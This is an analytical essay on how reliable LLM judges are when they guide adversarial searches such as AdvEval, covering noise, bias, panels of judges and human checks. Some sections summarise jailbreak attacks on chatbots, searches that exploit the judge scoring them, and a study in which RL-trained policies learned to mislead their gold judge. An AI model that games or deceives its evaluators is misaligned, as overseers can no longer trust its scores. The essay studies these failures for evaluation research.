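### Picking the best of 300

Averaging helps the generator learn more from its best earlier attempts, which it receives in order of score, because the order is more likely to be right. If single ratings have a standard deviation (σ) of 12 points, a judge that rates each candidate once will put two candidates that differ by 10 points in quality in the wrong order 28% of the time. If it rates each eight times, that falls to 5%. Averaging also makes the search less likely to end early because of a rating that is too high by chance.

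But the search then picks a winner, and errors tend to have favoured that winner. Suppose that all 300 candidates for an item deserve a rating of 50 and that the victim scores each of them 20. None of the texts is clearly good, so there is no valid R+ to find, but the candidate with the highest gold score still wins. On average, the highest of 300 independent draws from a normal distribution lies 2.88 standard deviations above the mean. With one rating per candidate, the winner therefore has a gold score of about 50 + 2.88 × 12, or 85. It passes both of AdvEval's thresholds, so the search records a false success.

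Averaging eight ratings reduces the standard deviation of the noise from 12 to 12/√8, or about 4.2. The winner now scores about 62, below the threshold of 70. If noise were the judge's only fault, averaging would have prevented the error.

Now suppose the judge's bias also varies between texts, with a standard deviation of 10. The gold scores have a standard deviation of √(10² + 12²/8), or 10.9, and the winner scores about 81. The false success is back. Even with unlimited ratings, the winner would score about 79. This table gives the average number of points by which the judge overrates the winner:

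| Ratings per candidate | Noise only | Noise and bias | Share of the second figure due to bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35 | 45 | 18 |
| 2 | 24 | 38 | 22 |
| 4 | 17 | 34 | 25 |
| 8 | 12 | 31 | 27 |
| 16 | 9 | 30 | 28 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 29 | 29 |

The last column rises with more averaging. When ratings are noisy, luck often decides which candidate wins. Averaging removes the luck, so the winner is more often a text that the judge consistently overrates.

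This example understates the benefit of averaging because its candidates are all equally good, so choosing well gains nothing. If their quality also varies with a standard deviation of 10, the winner of a search with one rating each is about 15.5 points better than the average candidate. With eight ratings it is 19.5 points better, and with unlimited ratings 20.4. Repeated ratings therefore find better texts, but the gold score still greatly overstates their quality. Real searches also differ from the example in other ways. Scores can't go above 100, and AdvEval's generator builds on earlier winners, so the errors of its candidates aren't independent.

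Rating only the winner again corrects for its luck with fewer ratings. AdvEval's success rule instead uses the same gold score that helped the text win. Suppose the judge rated each of the 300 equally good candidates once, then rated the winner eight more times. The luck that picked the winner wouldn't affect the new ratings, so their mean would overrate it by about 18 points rather than 45. This would take 308 ratings per item, compared with 2,400 for rating every candidate eight times. The remaining 18 points are bias, which more ratings from the same judge can't detect.

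### How large the two errors are in practice

The figures of 12 and 10 are illustrative. The most detailed measurements come from *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), in which Sunkavalli treated language models the way exam boards treat human markers. Twelve models each marked 977 Portuguese essays three times, using the official criteria and 0 to 1,000 scale of ENEM, Brazil's school-leaving exam. Eleven of them also marked 1,400 English essays. Sunkavalli fixed the hypotheses and analysis before collecting the data and reported the predictions that failed.

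The models were very consistent with themselves. Sunkavalli's measure, called dependability, is

variance between essays / (variance between essays + noise variance / k),

where k is the number of ratings. Nine of the twelve models reached 0.80 with a single rating, and the other three needed two. Judge bias doesn't appear in this formula at all, so a judge could have a dependability close to 1 and be wrong about every essay.

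The model judges differed widely in how strict they were. On average, the most lenient scored the Portuguese essays 30 points above the human scores, and the most severe scored them 189 points below. The usual agreement figures don't reveal this, because the judges' correlations with the human scores were all between 0.47 and 0.56. Two trained people marked each English essay, and their averages differed by about 1% of the scale, while the gap between the highest and lowest judges' averages was 15% to 33% of the scale.

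Sunkavalli also split the variation in the Portuguese scores into its sources. On a 100-point scale, the noise had a standard deviation of 4.3 points. The disagreement between judges about particular essays, after removing differences in overall severity, had a standard deviation of 5.9. With these figures, the winner in the example of 300 equally good candidates is overrated by 21 points with one rating per candidate, 17.5 with eight, and 17 with unlimited ratings. Seven extra ratings per candidate therefore remove less than a fifth of the error. The bias is probably larger than 5.9, since that figure measures only how far judges differ from each other and leaves out mistakes they all make.

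Averaging repeated ratings may help more in a search than it did in the audit. The audit's essays varied a lot in quality, so a little noise rarely changed their order. With the average variances in the study, dependability is 0.88 for one rating and 0.98 for eight. If the quality of the essays had varied only a third as much, which may be closer to the situation among 300 replies to the same line of dialogue, dependability would have been 0.45 for one rating and 0.87 for eight.

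The audit is a single-author preprint, and its human scores for the Portuguese essays are a rough standard because they come from websites where students submit practice work. The English essays have better human scores, and their results support the same conclusion. Sunkavalli found that on three of the four essay sets, no model came closer to the human scores than the two trained markers typically came to each other.

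Other studies from 2026 found the same pattern with different judges. For *MÖVE*, a benchmark of language models for German public administration, Dalerci, Michael and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o mini score 200 outputs per task ten times each. On a scale of 0 to 1, repeated scores for the same output had a standard deviation of 0.04 to 0.05, compared with 0.10 to 0.22 between three different models scoring the same outputs. They describe this as a variance two to four times larger, but those are ratios of standard deviations. The variance is roughly five to seventeen times larger.

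The examples suggest why more ratings wouldn't have closed the gap between the two judges. One criterion was whether an answer was faithful to its source. GPT-4o mini rejected answers unless the source explicitly stated the causal link, while Llama 3.3 70B accepted a reasonable inference. Each judge would apply its own standard again in repeated ratings.

A judge can even be more consistent and less accurate than another. Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, had nine people rate 300 short answers written by GPT-2, and had two small models rate each answer three times:

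| | LLaMA-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Gave the same score all three times | 97.3% | 92.3% |
| Correlation with the human average | 0.275 | 0.340 |
| Average overrating, out of 100 | 23.0 | 9.5 |

For LLaMA-3-8B, the mean of three ratings is almost always the same as the first rating. These judges are much weaker than the ones people would now choose for a search, and the nine human raters agreed unusually closely (average correlation 0.967), so the exact figures may not carry over. Still, the table gives clear reason not to take identical ratings as a sign of accuracy.

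### Where the noise is

Noise also varies widely between tasks. For each of 29 tasks, Yagubyan (2026, *The Coin Flip Judge?*) asked GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini to compare the same two answers 50 times. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts went against the judge's own majority. The median was only 4% for one judge and 6% for the other, because the judges gave almost the same verdict every time on about half the tasks, while their verdicts on a few were close to a coin toss.

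Yagubyan then worked out how many verdicts it takes for their majority to match the majority of all 50. One verdict matches 86.6% of the time. Three are enough for about 90%, and 11 for 95%. For the 15 least stable tasks, even 90% takes 15 verdicts, and 50 weren't enough to guarantee 95%. The answers in each pair were deliberately close in quality, so this is a hard test. It also measures only stability, because the standard is the judge's own majority, so a judge that preferred the worse answer in all 50 comparisons would get a perfect result.

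The two judges also scored each answer separately on a ten-point scale. Repeated scores for the same answer had a standard deviation of about 0.6, or 6 points out of 100. The mean of eight such ratings would have a 95% margin of error of about 4 points either way, compared with 12 for a single rating. AdvEval looks for gaps of more than 40 points, so 12 points of noise would rarely decide the result for a single text. Noise becomes a problem mainly because the search has 300 chances to find a text that passes by luck.

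Much of this noise comes from temperature, which the researcher controls. Temperature determines how freely a model samples less likely words, and at 0 the model should always choose the most likely one. In Sunkavalli's audit, the temperature of 0.7 accounted for between 38% and 100% of the noise, depending on the judge. When Yagubyan lowered the temperature from 1 to 0, the share of verdicts that disagreed with the majority fell from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Some variation usually remains even at 0. Dalerci and colleagues saw GPT-4o mini's scores change at that temperature with a fixed random seed, and OpenAI doesn't guarantee identical outputs under those settings.

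Setting the temperature to 0 therefore gives stable ratings with little compute, but the result differs from the mean. In the earlier example of a judge whose ratings split between 90 and 20, it would return 90 every time. The mean would have revealed the judge's uncertainty, whereas the constant 90 is a fixed error in the text's favour that a search can exploit. The setting doesn't correct severity either. In Sunkavalli's audit, the average scores at the two temperatures never differed by more than 9 points out of 1,000.

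### Spending the same ratings on several judges

If different judges make different mistakes, the obvious alternative to eight ratings from one judge is one rating from each of eight judges. With J judges giving r ratings each, and biases that are independent from judge to judge, the variance of the average error is

(variance of bias)/J + (variance of noise)/(J × r).

The number of ratings per judge appears only in the noise term. With the standard deviations of 10 and 12 from before, the winner among 300 equally good candidates comes out like this:

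| Eight ratings per candidate | Winner overrated by |
|---|---|
| One judge, eight ratings | 31 points |
| Two judges, four ratings each | 24 points |
| Four judges, two ratings each | 19 points |
| Eight judges, one rating each | 16 points |

All four rows use the same number of ratings. The gain is smaller when judges share errors. If their biases had a correlation of 0.5, eight judges would still overrate the winner by 25 points.

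Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026) tested a related idea on leaderboards in *CyclicJudge*. Five models answered the MT-Bench questions, and the same five models judged all the answers. With five judge calls per question, a ranking from a single judge put the wrong model first 51.3% of the time. Rotating the five judges, so that each scored an equal share of the answers, lowered this to 20.0% with the same number of calls. Having all five judges score one answer per question gave 27.2%. Adding questions or answers doesn't reduce the error from the choice of judge, which in the paper's formula shrinks only as the number of judges grows. The test treats the full panel's ranking as correct, so it doesn't measure whether the panel agrees with people.

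Rotating judges would also be a poor choice inside a search. It works for a leaderboard because every model's average contains the same mixture of strict and lenient judges. But a search compares individual texts, and if a different judge rated each candidate, those rated by the most lenient judge would tend to win. Every candidate should therefore get the same panel. Chen and colleagues say that the gold evaluator can be an ensemble of several strong models, and that attacking a strong victim such as InstructGPT requires one, but in their main experiments they used a single judge at a time.

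Scoring each aspect of a reply in a separate call could also be more useful than asking one judge the same question eight times. AdvEval's dialogue prompt asks for one total that covers five aspects of a reply. When a judge scores several aspects in a single call, its general impression tends to influence all the scores, which exam researchers call the halo effect. When Sunkavalli had six of the cheaper models score each aspect of an essay in a separate call, the usual measure of halo roughly halved, from a median of 0.31 to 0.16. Five calls for five aspects would cost less than eight ratings, but nobody has tested whether the total would then be closer to human ratings.

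### When eight ratings are worth the money

Sunkavalli's 110,571 calls cost about $460, or 0.4 cents each. At that price, rating each of the 30,000 candidates in the earlier estimate once would cost about $125, and rating each eight times would cost about $1,000. The seven extra ratings are affordable, but they would account for most of the total cost.

Repeated ratings are worth paying for when the noise is large compared with the bias that varies between texts. A researcher can check this before the search by having two judges rate the same 50 candidates eight times each, which takes 800 ratings and costs about $3. If one judge's ratings of the same text differ as much as the two judges' averages do, repetition will help. If each judge gives a text the same score every time but the two judges' scores are far apart, the money is better spent on a second judge. The evidence from 2026 suggests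 that this second result will be more common.

Even a noisy judge doesn't need to rate every candidate eight times. A reply that gets 15 on its first rating won't win a search for good texts. The judge could rate every candidate once and give seven more ratings only to those that enter the top ten, since only those go back to the generator. If good and bad candidates came in random order, about 44 of the 300 would enter the top ten at some point, and the search would need about 600 ratings per item instead of 2,400. A search whose candidates keep improving would need more. Mouzouni tested a similar method for majority votes that stops sampling once the order of the leading answers is clear, and it cut the cost of the calls by about half.

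A small number of human ratings can correct for a judge's severity. Sunkavalli compared each judge's scores with human scores on a few "anchor" essays and subtracted the average difference from the judge's other scores. Without this correction, the judges' typical error was 191 points out of 1,000. It fell to 167 with ten anchor essays, 162 with 30, and 160 with 100, so most of the benefit came from the first ten. The remaining error is mostly disagreement about particular essays, which no single offset can correct. The offset may also vary with essay quality. On two of the four English essay sets, the judges were harsher on good essays than on weak ones, and on another they were harsher on the weak ones.

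A judge's offset can also change when the model is updated. Between two successive versions of Claude Sonnet, the average score for the same essays fell by 133 points. A team that repeated an AdvEval search with an updated judge could see its success rates change even if the victim hadn't, and more ratings from the new version wouldn't show why. Having both versions rate the same 20 texts would usually be enough to detect the shift. In Sunkavalli's data, this check caught four of the five version changes at least 86% of the time.

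The remaining errors are the judge's mistakes about individual texts, and human raters are needed to find them. The seven extra judge ratings per candidate cost up to $870 for 100 items, while three human ratings of each of the 100 final texts would cost $24 to $60 at the rates assumed earlier. A team that can't afford both should use one judge rating per candidate and pay for the human ratings.

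## Does the judge still agree with people on optimised text?

Human ratings of a search's final texts are affordable, and Chen and colleagues collected some. They took 260 texts from each of three attacks (AdvEval, TextFooler and BERT-Attack) and had nine PhD students label them good or bad. Three students labelled each text, and the majority decided. To compare the gold evaluator with the students, the researchers turned each gold score into the same kind of label, with 50 as the dividing line. The two matched this often, in per cent:

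| Attack | Dialogue | Summaries | Questions | All 260 texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 85.0 | 78.3 | 99.0 | 88.8 |
| BERT-Attack | 78.0 | 83.3 | 90.0 | 83.8 |
| AdvEval | 75.0 | 78.3 | 72.0 | 74.6 |

The last column follows from the sampling plan, which works out at 100 dialogue replies, 60 summaries and 100 questions per attack.

Chen and colleagues report that the judge's accuracy is "over 80%" and conclude that it is a viable substitute for people. Its accuracy averages 82% over all three attacks, but two thirds of the texts in that average come from attacks that never used the gold score. The judge misjudged 66 of the 260 texts produced by AdvEval itself, about one in four.

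The samples are too small to say much about each task, and most of the evidence that the judge does worse on AdvEval's texts comes from questions. The drop there from 99% to 72% is far larger than chance would explain. On dialogue, the 10-point difference between TextFooler and AdvEval has a margin of error of 11 points, and on summaries there is no difference between them.

Good-or-bad labels also miss any error that doesn't cross the dividing line. If the judge gives a reply 85 and people would give it 55, both scores count as good, even though the judge's score is 30 points too high and the human score is well below AdvEval's threshold of 70. In the earlier example of 300 equally good candidates, the winner was overrated by about 30 points, so the check may have missed quite a few errors of this kind.

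### Easy texts or an exploited judge

The lower accuracy may mean that the search found texts that the judge misrates, as critics of a fixed judge would predict. Alternatively, the older attacks may produce texts that are unusually easy to rate.

The printed examples suggest that the older attacks' texts are easy to judge. For R−, TextFooler and BERT-Attack start from a randomly chosen response, usually unrelated to the item. For an article about Chinese dynasties, BERT-Attack produced "which ranking did Harvard find in war?", which a rater could reject without reading the article. AdvEval's R− question for the same article asks for the only dynasty that the text describes as holding the Mandate of Heaven. The supplied answer is the Ming dynasty, but in the article the Yuan hold it, so the question is bad. A hurried reader could easily miss this.

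The accuracy figures for TextFooler and AdvEval also measure different things. An AdvEval text counts as a success only if the gold evaluator has already rated it the way the attacker wants. Most AdvEval searches against the victims in this sample succeeded, so the judge's accuracy on these texts is roughly the share of recorded successes that people confirm.

TextFooler's sample can't have been like that. The students rated 65% of its 160 R+ texts bad, or 104, but the judge was wrong about only 29 of all 260 TextFooler texts. It must therefore have rated at least 75 of those 104 bad as well. Under AdvEval's rule, each of those 75 was a failed attack, and rejecting it counts as a correct judgement.

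On TextFooler's recorded successes alone, the judge may have done no better than on AdvEval's. If all 29 errors were bad R+ texts that it called good, it would have called 85 of the R+ texts good and been wrong about 34% of them. We can't tell from the published figures how the errors were actually distributed, so the gap between 89% and 75% is rather weak evidence that the search exploited the judge. Whatever the explanation, people rejected the judge's verdict on about a quarter of AdvEval's texts, and this is the figure that affects AdvEval's success rates.

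Chen and colleagues already had texts that could help separate the two explanations. When they ran the search without the gold evaluator, the same model wrote replies to the same kinds of conversation, but the search did not select replies for their gold scores. If the judge were also right about only 75% of these replies, the likely cause would be that fluent, borderline replies are hard to rate. If it were right about 90%, selection for gold scores would be the better explanation.

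### How often a fourth person would match the majority

Chen and colleagues report agreement between students of 0.77 on dialogue, 0.77 on summaries and 0.68 on questions, and are reassured that the judge's accuracy is close to the highest of these. This comparison is misleading because agreement between students compares one fallible person with another, while the judge's accuracy compares it with the majority vote of three students, which removes many individual mistakes. A reasonably accurate judge will match such a majority more often than it matches a single student.

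A fairer test is how often a fourth student would match the majority. Suppose each student labels a text correctly with probability a, independently of the others. Two students then agree with probability

a² + (1 − a)².

If students make errors independently, 77% agreement between two of them implies that each is right about 87% of the time. The majority of three such students would then be right 95% of the time, and a fourth student would agree with that majority on 83% of texts.

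But 0.77 may not be a percentage. Chen and colleagues don't name the statistic, and although they write it as 77% in places, it could be a kappa, which corrects for lucky matches:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

The difference is large. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a test of undesirable behaviour in chatbots, pairs of people agreed on 88.9% of items, and the kappa was only 0.76. If half of AdvEval's texts are good, chance agreement is 50%, and a kappa of 0.77 means that the students agreed on 88.5% of texts. The table shows what each interpretation implies:

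| Task | Judge on AdvEval's texts | Fourth student, if the figure is a percentage | Fourth student, if it is a kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | 75% | 83% | 93% |
| Summaries | 78% | 83% | 93% |
| Questions | 72% | 74% | 89% |

The judge is 2 to 8 points worse than another student if the figures are percentages, and 15 to 18 points worse if they are kappas.

The results for questions suggest that the agreement figure of 0.68 is a kappa rather than a percentage. If it were a percentage, each student would be right 80% of the time and the majority 90% of the time, so even a perfect judge would match the majority on only about 90% of texts. The gold evaluator matched the majority on 99% of TextFooler's questions. But students may have found those questions much easier than the rest. The agreement figures appear to cover all three attacks together. If people agreed less on AdvEval's texts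 than on the others, the last two columns set too high a standard for the judge.

This kind of mismatch is still common. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), for example, compares the judge's correlation with the raters' consensus to the average correlation between pairs of human raters, and treats the human figure as a practical ceiling for the judge. A judge could exceed that ceiling without being any better than a person, because a consensus contains less noise than one person's ratings.

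Two other recent papers compare a judge's agreement with individual people to the agreement between people. In *EUDAIMONIA*, the judge agreed with individual people on 86.7% of items, and people agreed with each other on 88.9%. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026), the correlation between judges and individual people for task quality was 0.418, or 88% of the 0.474 between people. On two scales that were more subjective, it was only 58% and 66% of the human level. A judge can therefore come close to human agreement on ordinary text, particularly when the criterion is clear, so AdvEval's 75% looks less like a general limit of model judges.

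### Human labels from attacks on chatbots

A much larger set of human labels comes from safety testing, where an attacker tries to make a chatbot comply with harmful requests and a judge decides whether each response is harmful. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) ran five common attacks on four open-weight chatbots, using 100 requests from a standard benchmark. The simplest attack repeated the plain request many times, while others rewrote or optimised the prompt automatically. People rated 6,642 responses from 1 (a refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and ratings of 3 or more counted as harmful. The researchers rated 2,370 responses themselves and paid a labelling service to rate the rest. When they checked 90 of the service's assignments, they agreed with it 95% of the time on whether a response was harmful.

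They used these labels to test four judges on 2,746 responses. For every combination of chatbot and attack, half the responses were harmful, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time. The judges did little better on average. One was right 59% of the time and another 51%. Moving the judges' thresholds didn't help much, because their scores barely separated harmful responses from harmless ones.

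One comparison in the study is fairly close to AdvEval's setting. It compares an attack that optimises the prompt without using a judge with a variant that feeds a judge's score back into the search. JailJudge, one of the four judges, scored a random harmful response from Llama-3.1-8B above a random harmless one 64% of the time for the attack without feedback and 48% of the time for the variant with it. This drop is what you'd expect if feedback leads a search to exploit judges, but the result covers only one judge and one chatbot, and the feedback may have come from a different judge.

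The headline result needs considerable caution. To save labelling effort, the researchers had people rate only the responses that another judge, StrongREJECT, had flagged as harmful. The harmless half of the test set therefore consists entirely of StrongREJECT's false positives and contains no plain refusals, which are easy to classify.

Suppose an attack produces 10,000 responses, of which 9,700 are plain refusals and StrongREJECT flags the other 300. A judge that recognises every refusal and guesses about the rest would be right on 98.5% of all responses but only 50% of the flagged ones. Near-chance accuracy in this study is therefore compatible with the high accuracy that earlier studies found. The lower figure is more relevant to someone running a search, because a search also returns only texts that a judge has picked out.

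The four judges are specialised safety classifiers, not general models like PaLM 2 or GPT-4. The difference matters because, in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026), a classifier flagged too many responses as harmful, while general models missed many harmful ones. Some of the disagreement may also come from how harm is defined. The raters counted a response as harmful if the chatbot was trying to comply, even if its instructions wouldn't work. A judge that looks for usable instructions would disagree with the raters about such responses, even if it read them correctly.

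### Whether harm rose as the search went on

The researchers also tracked responses over the course of each attack. Human ratings of harmfulness stayed roughly flat, though they should have risen if optimisation had worked as intended. The judges became no more accurate.

This looks like the overoptimisation that Gao and colleagues measured, except that here the judges' scores didn't rise consistently either. The result therefore doesn't show a search raising a judge's scores while true quality doesn't improve.

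The filter could also have produced the flat line. The researchers suspect that the attacks mainly stop the chatbot from refusing and don't make its answers more harmful once it complies. If so, an attack could make progress by turning more refusals into compliant answers, but the filter had removed most of the refusals before anyone rated them. Harm among the remaining responses would start fairly high and probably rise little. To measure a search's progress, people need to rate a sample of everything it produces at each stage, including the texts that the judge rejects.

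### Correcting a success rate for false alarms

Precision is the share of the judge's positive verdicts that people confirm. *A Coin Flip for Safety* uses it for a simple correction:

corrected success rate = reported success rate × precision.

If a judge marks an attack as successful on 80% of requests and people confirm 60% of those verdicts, the corrected success rate is 48%. In one comparison, an attack that samples many slightly altered prompts had the highest reported success rate and the lowest corrected one.

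That attack makes up to 10,000 attempts per request, and each attempt could produce a false alarm. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless response in 1,000, a search with 300 attempts has a 26% chance of at least one false alarm, and a search with 10,000 is almost certain to have one. Comparing two attacks by whether the judge ever flagged a response is therefore partly a comparison of how many attempts each attack made. Chen and colleagues avoided most of this problem by giving every attack the same budget.

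The correction depends on the precision, which the study reports inconsistently. It gives 1,437 harmful responses as 78% of the total and 5,205 harmless ones as 22%, but 1,437 is only 22% of the combined 6,642, so the percentages appear to be swapped. People confirmed 22% of StrongREJECT's positive verdicts if the counts are right, or 78% if the percentages are, so a reported success rate of 90% would shrink to 19% or 71% respectively. The counts are probably right, because the researchers also say that there were fewer responses at each higher level of harm. However, they call the two groups relatively balanced, which fits neither version.

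Multiplying the reported success rate by the judge's precision removes false successes but doesn't add the real ones the judge missed. In *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, this correction removed about 16% of the success rate reported by the over-flagging classifier. It didn't suit the general models, because their main error was missing harmful responses. This limitation matters less for AdvEval, because a missed success makes an attack look weaker than it is, whereas a false success counts the judge's mistake as the victim evaluator's.

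AdvEval includes a human check, so the correction can be tried on its results. The calculation below assumes that the AdvEval sample consisted of recorded successes, as the paper's appendix suggests, and that precision was the same for R+ and R−. It uses the older attacks' reported rates without correction, which favours those attacks.

| Task | AdvEval, reported | AdvEval, corrected | Best older attack, reported |
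|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue, R+ | 84.8% | 64% | 21.6% |
| Dialogue, R− | 92.5% | 69% | 54.8% |
| Summaries, R+ | 85.0% | 67% | 31.6% |
| Summaries, R− | 58.8% | 46% | 23.9% |
| Questions, R+ | 60.6% | 44% | 35.5% |
| Questions, R− | 92.7% | 67% | 60.7% |

AdvEval still comes out ahead everywhere, although only by 6 to 8 points on questions. The corrected rates also support its main claim, that these evaluators are easy to fool, since even the lowest is 44%. But the rates for individual directions are uncertain. The dialogue sample contained 60 R+ and 40 R− texts, and Chen and colleagues don't say how the judge's 25 errors divide between them. People could have confirmed as few as 58% of the R+ successes, if all the errors were R+ texts, or as few as 38% of the R− successes, if all were R− texts. Publishing the students' labels for each direction would settle this without new ratings.

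*A Coin Flip for Safety* also recommends collecting several positive verdicts per request instead of stopping at the first. If each positive verdict independently has a 22% chance of being right, the chance that at least one of five is right is 71%. But AdvEval's generator builds new candidates from earlier winners, so five high-scoring candidates for the same item may well share the same flaw. Returning five would still be an easy improvement if people then read all of them.

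### Adding more judges

A panel helps much less when its members make the same mistakes, as the four safety judges often did. The researchers tested each judge on the responses that the other three had got wrong. Judges that were right 51% to 59% of the time on the whole set were right only 17% to 30% of the time on these responses. If their mistakes had been independent, their accuracy would not have fallen like this.

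On some requests, the judges were almost unanimous and still wrong, and their average score didn't clearly correlate with the human ratings. Because of the filter, every harmless response in this test had already fooled StrongREJECT and may well fool similar classifiers too, so a panel might do better on an unfiltered sample. But a search also selects texts that fool the judge it exploits, so a second judge would face much the same difficulty.

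The researchers also selected the 41 of 100 requests on which the judges were most accurate. Average accuracy on these was 70%, which is probably a little optimistic because they used the same labels to choose the requests and to measure accuracy. This kind of selection is also poorly suited to adversarial testing, because a team that kept only the items its judge could rate easily would lose many of the borderline texts on which an evaluator is likely to fail.

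### Training a model against a copy of the judge

General language models can also fail under optimisation. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, used gpt-oss-120b, a large open-weight model, as their gold judge. The experiment had three steps:

1. The gold judge scored about 164,000 answers from 0 to 9.
2. The researchers trained smaller judges, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, to reproduce those scores. Some gave a score directly, and others wrote out their reasoning first.
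3. They used reinforcement learning to train three chat models (the policies) to please one of the small judges, and had the gold judge score the policies' answers to 1,000 new prompts as training went on.

Policies trained with small judges that scored directly showed ordinary overoptimisation. They ended up with nearly perfect scores from their training judge, while their gold scores rose at first and then collapsed. Larger judges delayed the collapse and allowed a higher peak, but didn't prevent the collapse. Neither did a penalty for drifting from the original model, or a set of written criteria from the gold judge for each prompt. The small judges gave probability-weighted scores, so the failures came from bias rather than sampling noise.

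With small judges that reasoned before scoring, the policies' gold scores rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 training steps and then suddenly much faster. When the researchers read the answers, they found that a policy with very high scores had learned to mislead the gold judge instead of doing what the user asked. All of the more than 100 examples they inspected used the same strategy, and rewriting the judge's instructions to guard against it didn't help. The gold scores alone would have suggested that the small judges had solved the problem.

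The misleading answers also fooled a judge that was not used in training. On Arena-Hard, a popular benchmark, GPT-4.1 preferred the answers of one such policy, built from an 8-billion-parameter model, to those of a much stronger baseline in about 90% of creative-writing comparisons. The other two policies did less well there. Checking results with a second strong judge can therefore fail to catch the first judge's mistakes.

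The experiment also shows that a judge's agreement score on ordinary text predicts little. Liu and colleagues trained some reasoning judges on the gold judge's written reasoning and others by reinforcement learning alone. One judge of each kind had almost the same agreement with the gold judge, at 85.9 and 86.0 on a scale where 100 is perfect. Policies trained with the judge that had learned from the gold judge's reasoning kept gaining higher scores from the gold judge, while those trained with the other judge collapsed. Calderon and colleagues' test, or any other test on ordinary replies, could hardly have distinguished the two judges.

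AdvEval's search is much smaller. Each policy in this experiment trained for up to 1,200 steps with at least 1,024 scored answers per step, more than a million in total, and the sudden improvement came only after roughly 700,000. AdvEval scores 300 candidates per item. It also starts over with each item and never changes the generator's weights, so a trick that works on one conversation can't carry over to the next. These differences make AdvEval less likely to discover an elaborate way to mislead its judge. But the policies never received scores from gpt-oss-120b during training. They found its weakness through a small copy, whereas AdvEval's generator receives feedback that includes the gold score.

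The researchers read the outputs themselves but collected no other human ratings for this experiment. Their reading was enough because the fault was obvious. A judge that slightly overrates confident but unhelpful replies would be harder to catch by reading 100 examples. To catch it, people would have to rate the texts without knowing their scores.

Optimising against automatic scores doesn't always end this badly. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) compares a model before and after reinforcement learning. The trained version won 63.3% of comparisons and lost 13.3% when judged by a majority of four model judges, and won 50.7% and lost 8.7% when judged by a majority of human raters. The model judges exaggerated the improvement, giving the trained version a 50-point lead where people gave it 42, but people saw an improvement too. The study was small and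 the raters were not experts, so it is a modest counterexample.

### Rating one search at several stages

None of these studies measures how far the judge's scores drift from people's during a single AdvEval-style search. Chen and colleagues had people label only the final texts. The chatbot study followed its attacks over time but filtered the responses, and Liu and colleagues used a model as their standard throughout.

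The earlier suggestion of rating the leading candidate after 10, 30, 100 and 300 attempts would fill most of this gap. It needs a second search for comparison, because a growing difference between gold and human scores could mean that the later texts are harder to rate. For each item, the researcher would run one search with the gold score in the feedback and another with the victim's score alone, using the same candidate-writing model, the same victim and all 300 attempts in both. If the judge's overrating of R+ texts grew only in the search that used its scores, the search would be exploiting the judge. If it grew equally in both, the texts would probably be getting harder to rate. R− texts would need a separate test, since the danger there is underrating.

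People should rate on the same 100-point scale as the judge, so that the experiment can detect a reply that the judge rates 85 and people rate 55. They also shouldn't know which search or stage a text comes from. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026), three raters scored 150 responses without knowing the model, the training step or the judge's score. The researchers then left out one rater at a time, much as in Calderon and colleagues' test. Agreement with the other two was 0.786 for the judge and 0.807 for the held-out person (Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect). The judge therefore agreed with people almost as well as another person did, but it only measured the results of the training, while a different judge supplied the rewards. In an AdvEval search, the gold evaluator both guides the search and measures its results.

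With 100 items, two searches, four stages and three raters per text, the experiment needs 2,400 ratings. At 30 seconds a rating, that is 20 hours of work, which would cost $192 to $480 at the pay assumed earlier. If the change in the judge's overrating between the first and last stages varies across items with a standard deviation of 25 points, the experiment would measure the average change in each search to within 5 points either way, and the difference between the two searches to within 7. It would easily detect a 20-point rise in overrating from exploitation, but would need far more items to detect a 3-point rise. The best victim to start with is a strong one such as InstructGPT, where false successes are most likely.

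## Is the judge independent of the generator and the evaluator under attack?

In a search like AdvEval, the judge can be too similar to the generator or to the victim evaluator. Chen and colleagues used the same model to write the candidates and to judge them, for consistency and simplicity. If that model favors its own style, it may score a reply higher than people would. If the judge resembles the victim evaluator, both may misjudge a reply in the same way, so their scores match and the search misses the error.

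Self-preference is a judge's tendency to overrate its own text. It would raise AdvEval's success rate for R+ and lower it for R−. Suppose PaLM 2 gives its own replies 10 points too many. In a search for R+, a reply that people would rate 62 gets 72 and passes the threshold of 70. In a search for R−, a reply that people would rate 25 gets 35, so a real success is not counted.

Self-preference could also explain why the judge was less accurate on AdvEval's texts than on those from the older attacks. The judging model wrote the AdvEval texts, whereas TextFooler and BERT-Attack edited existing ones. Comparing AdvEval with a search that leaves out the gold score wouldn't rule out self-preference, because the same model writes the candidates in both.

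### Four combinations of right and wrong

If the judge and the victim each simply call a text good or bad, there are four possible cases:

| | Victim right | Victim wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Judge right | They agree, and there is no error to find | They disagree, and the search finds a real error |
| Judge wrong | They disagree, and the search reports a false error | They agree, and the search misses a real error |

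In the restaurant conversation, "You'll never eat better" is a real R+ if the judge rates it 90 and the victim rates it 15. If both rate it 15, the victim has made the same mistake, but the feedback score is zero, so the generator isn't rewarded for writing similar replies. If the judge rates "It's a most popular flat" 85 and the victim rates it 20, the search counts the victim's correct score as a mistake.

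Let v be the share of texts the victim gets wrong, j the share the judge gets wrong, and s the share that both get wrong. The search can then find v − s real errors, may report j − s false ones, and misses s. Suppose the victim is wrong about 200 of 1,000 texts and the judge about 100:

| | Both wrong | Real errors found | False errors reported | Share of reports that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
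| Independent errors | 20 | 180 | 80 | 69% |
| Mostly shared errors | 80 | 120 | 20 | 86% |

A judge that resembles the evaluator under attack finds fewer real errors, but a larger share of the errors it reports are real. If people checked only the final texts, this judge would look like the better choice, because those are all texts on which the two models disagree. To find the missed errors, people also have to rate some texts on which the models agree.

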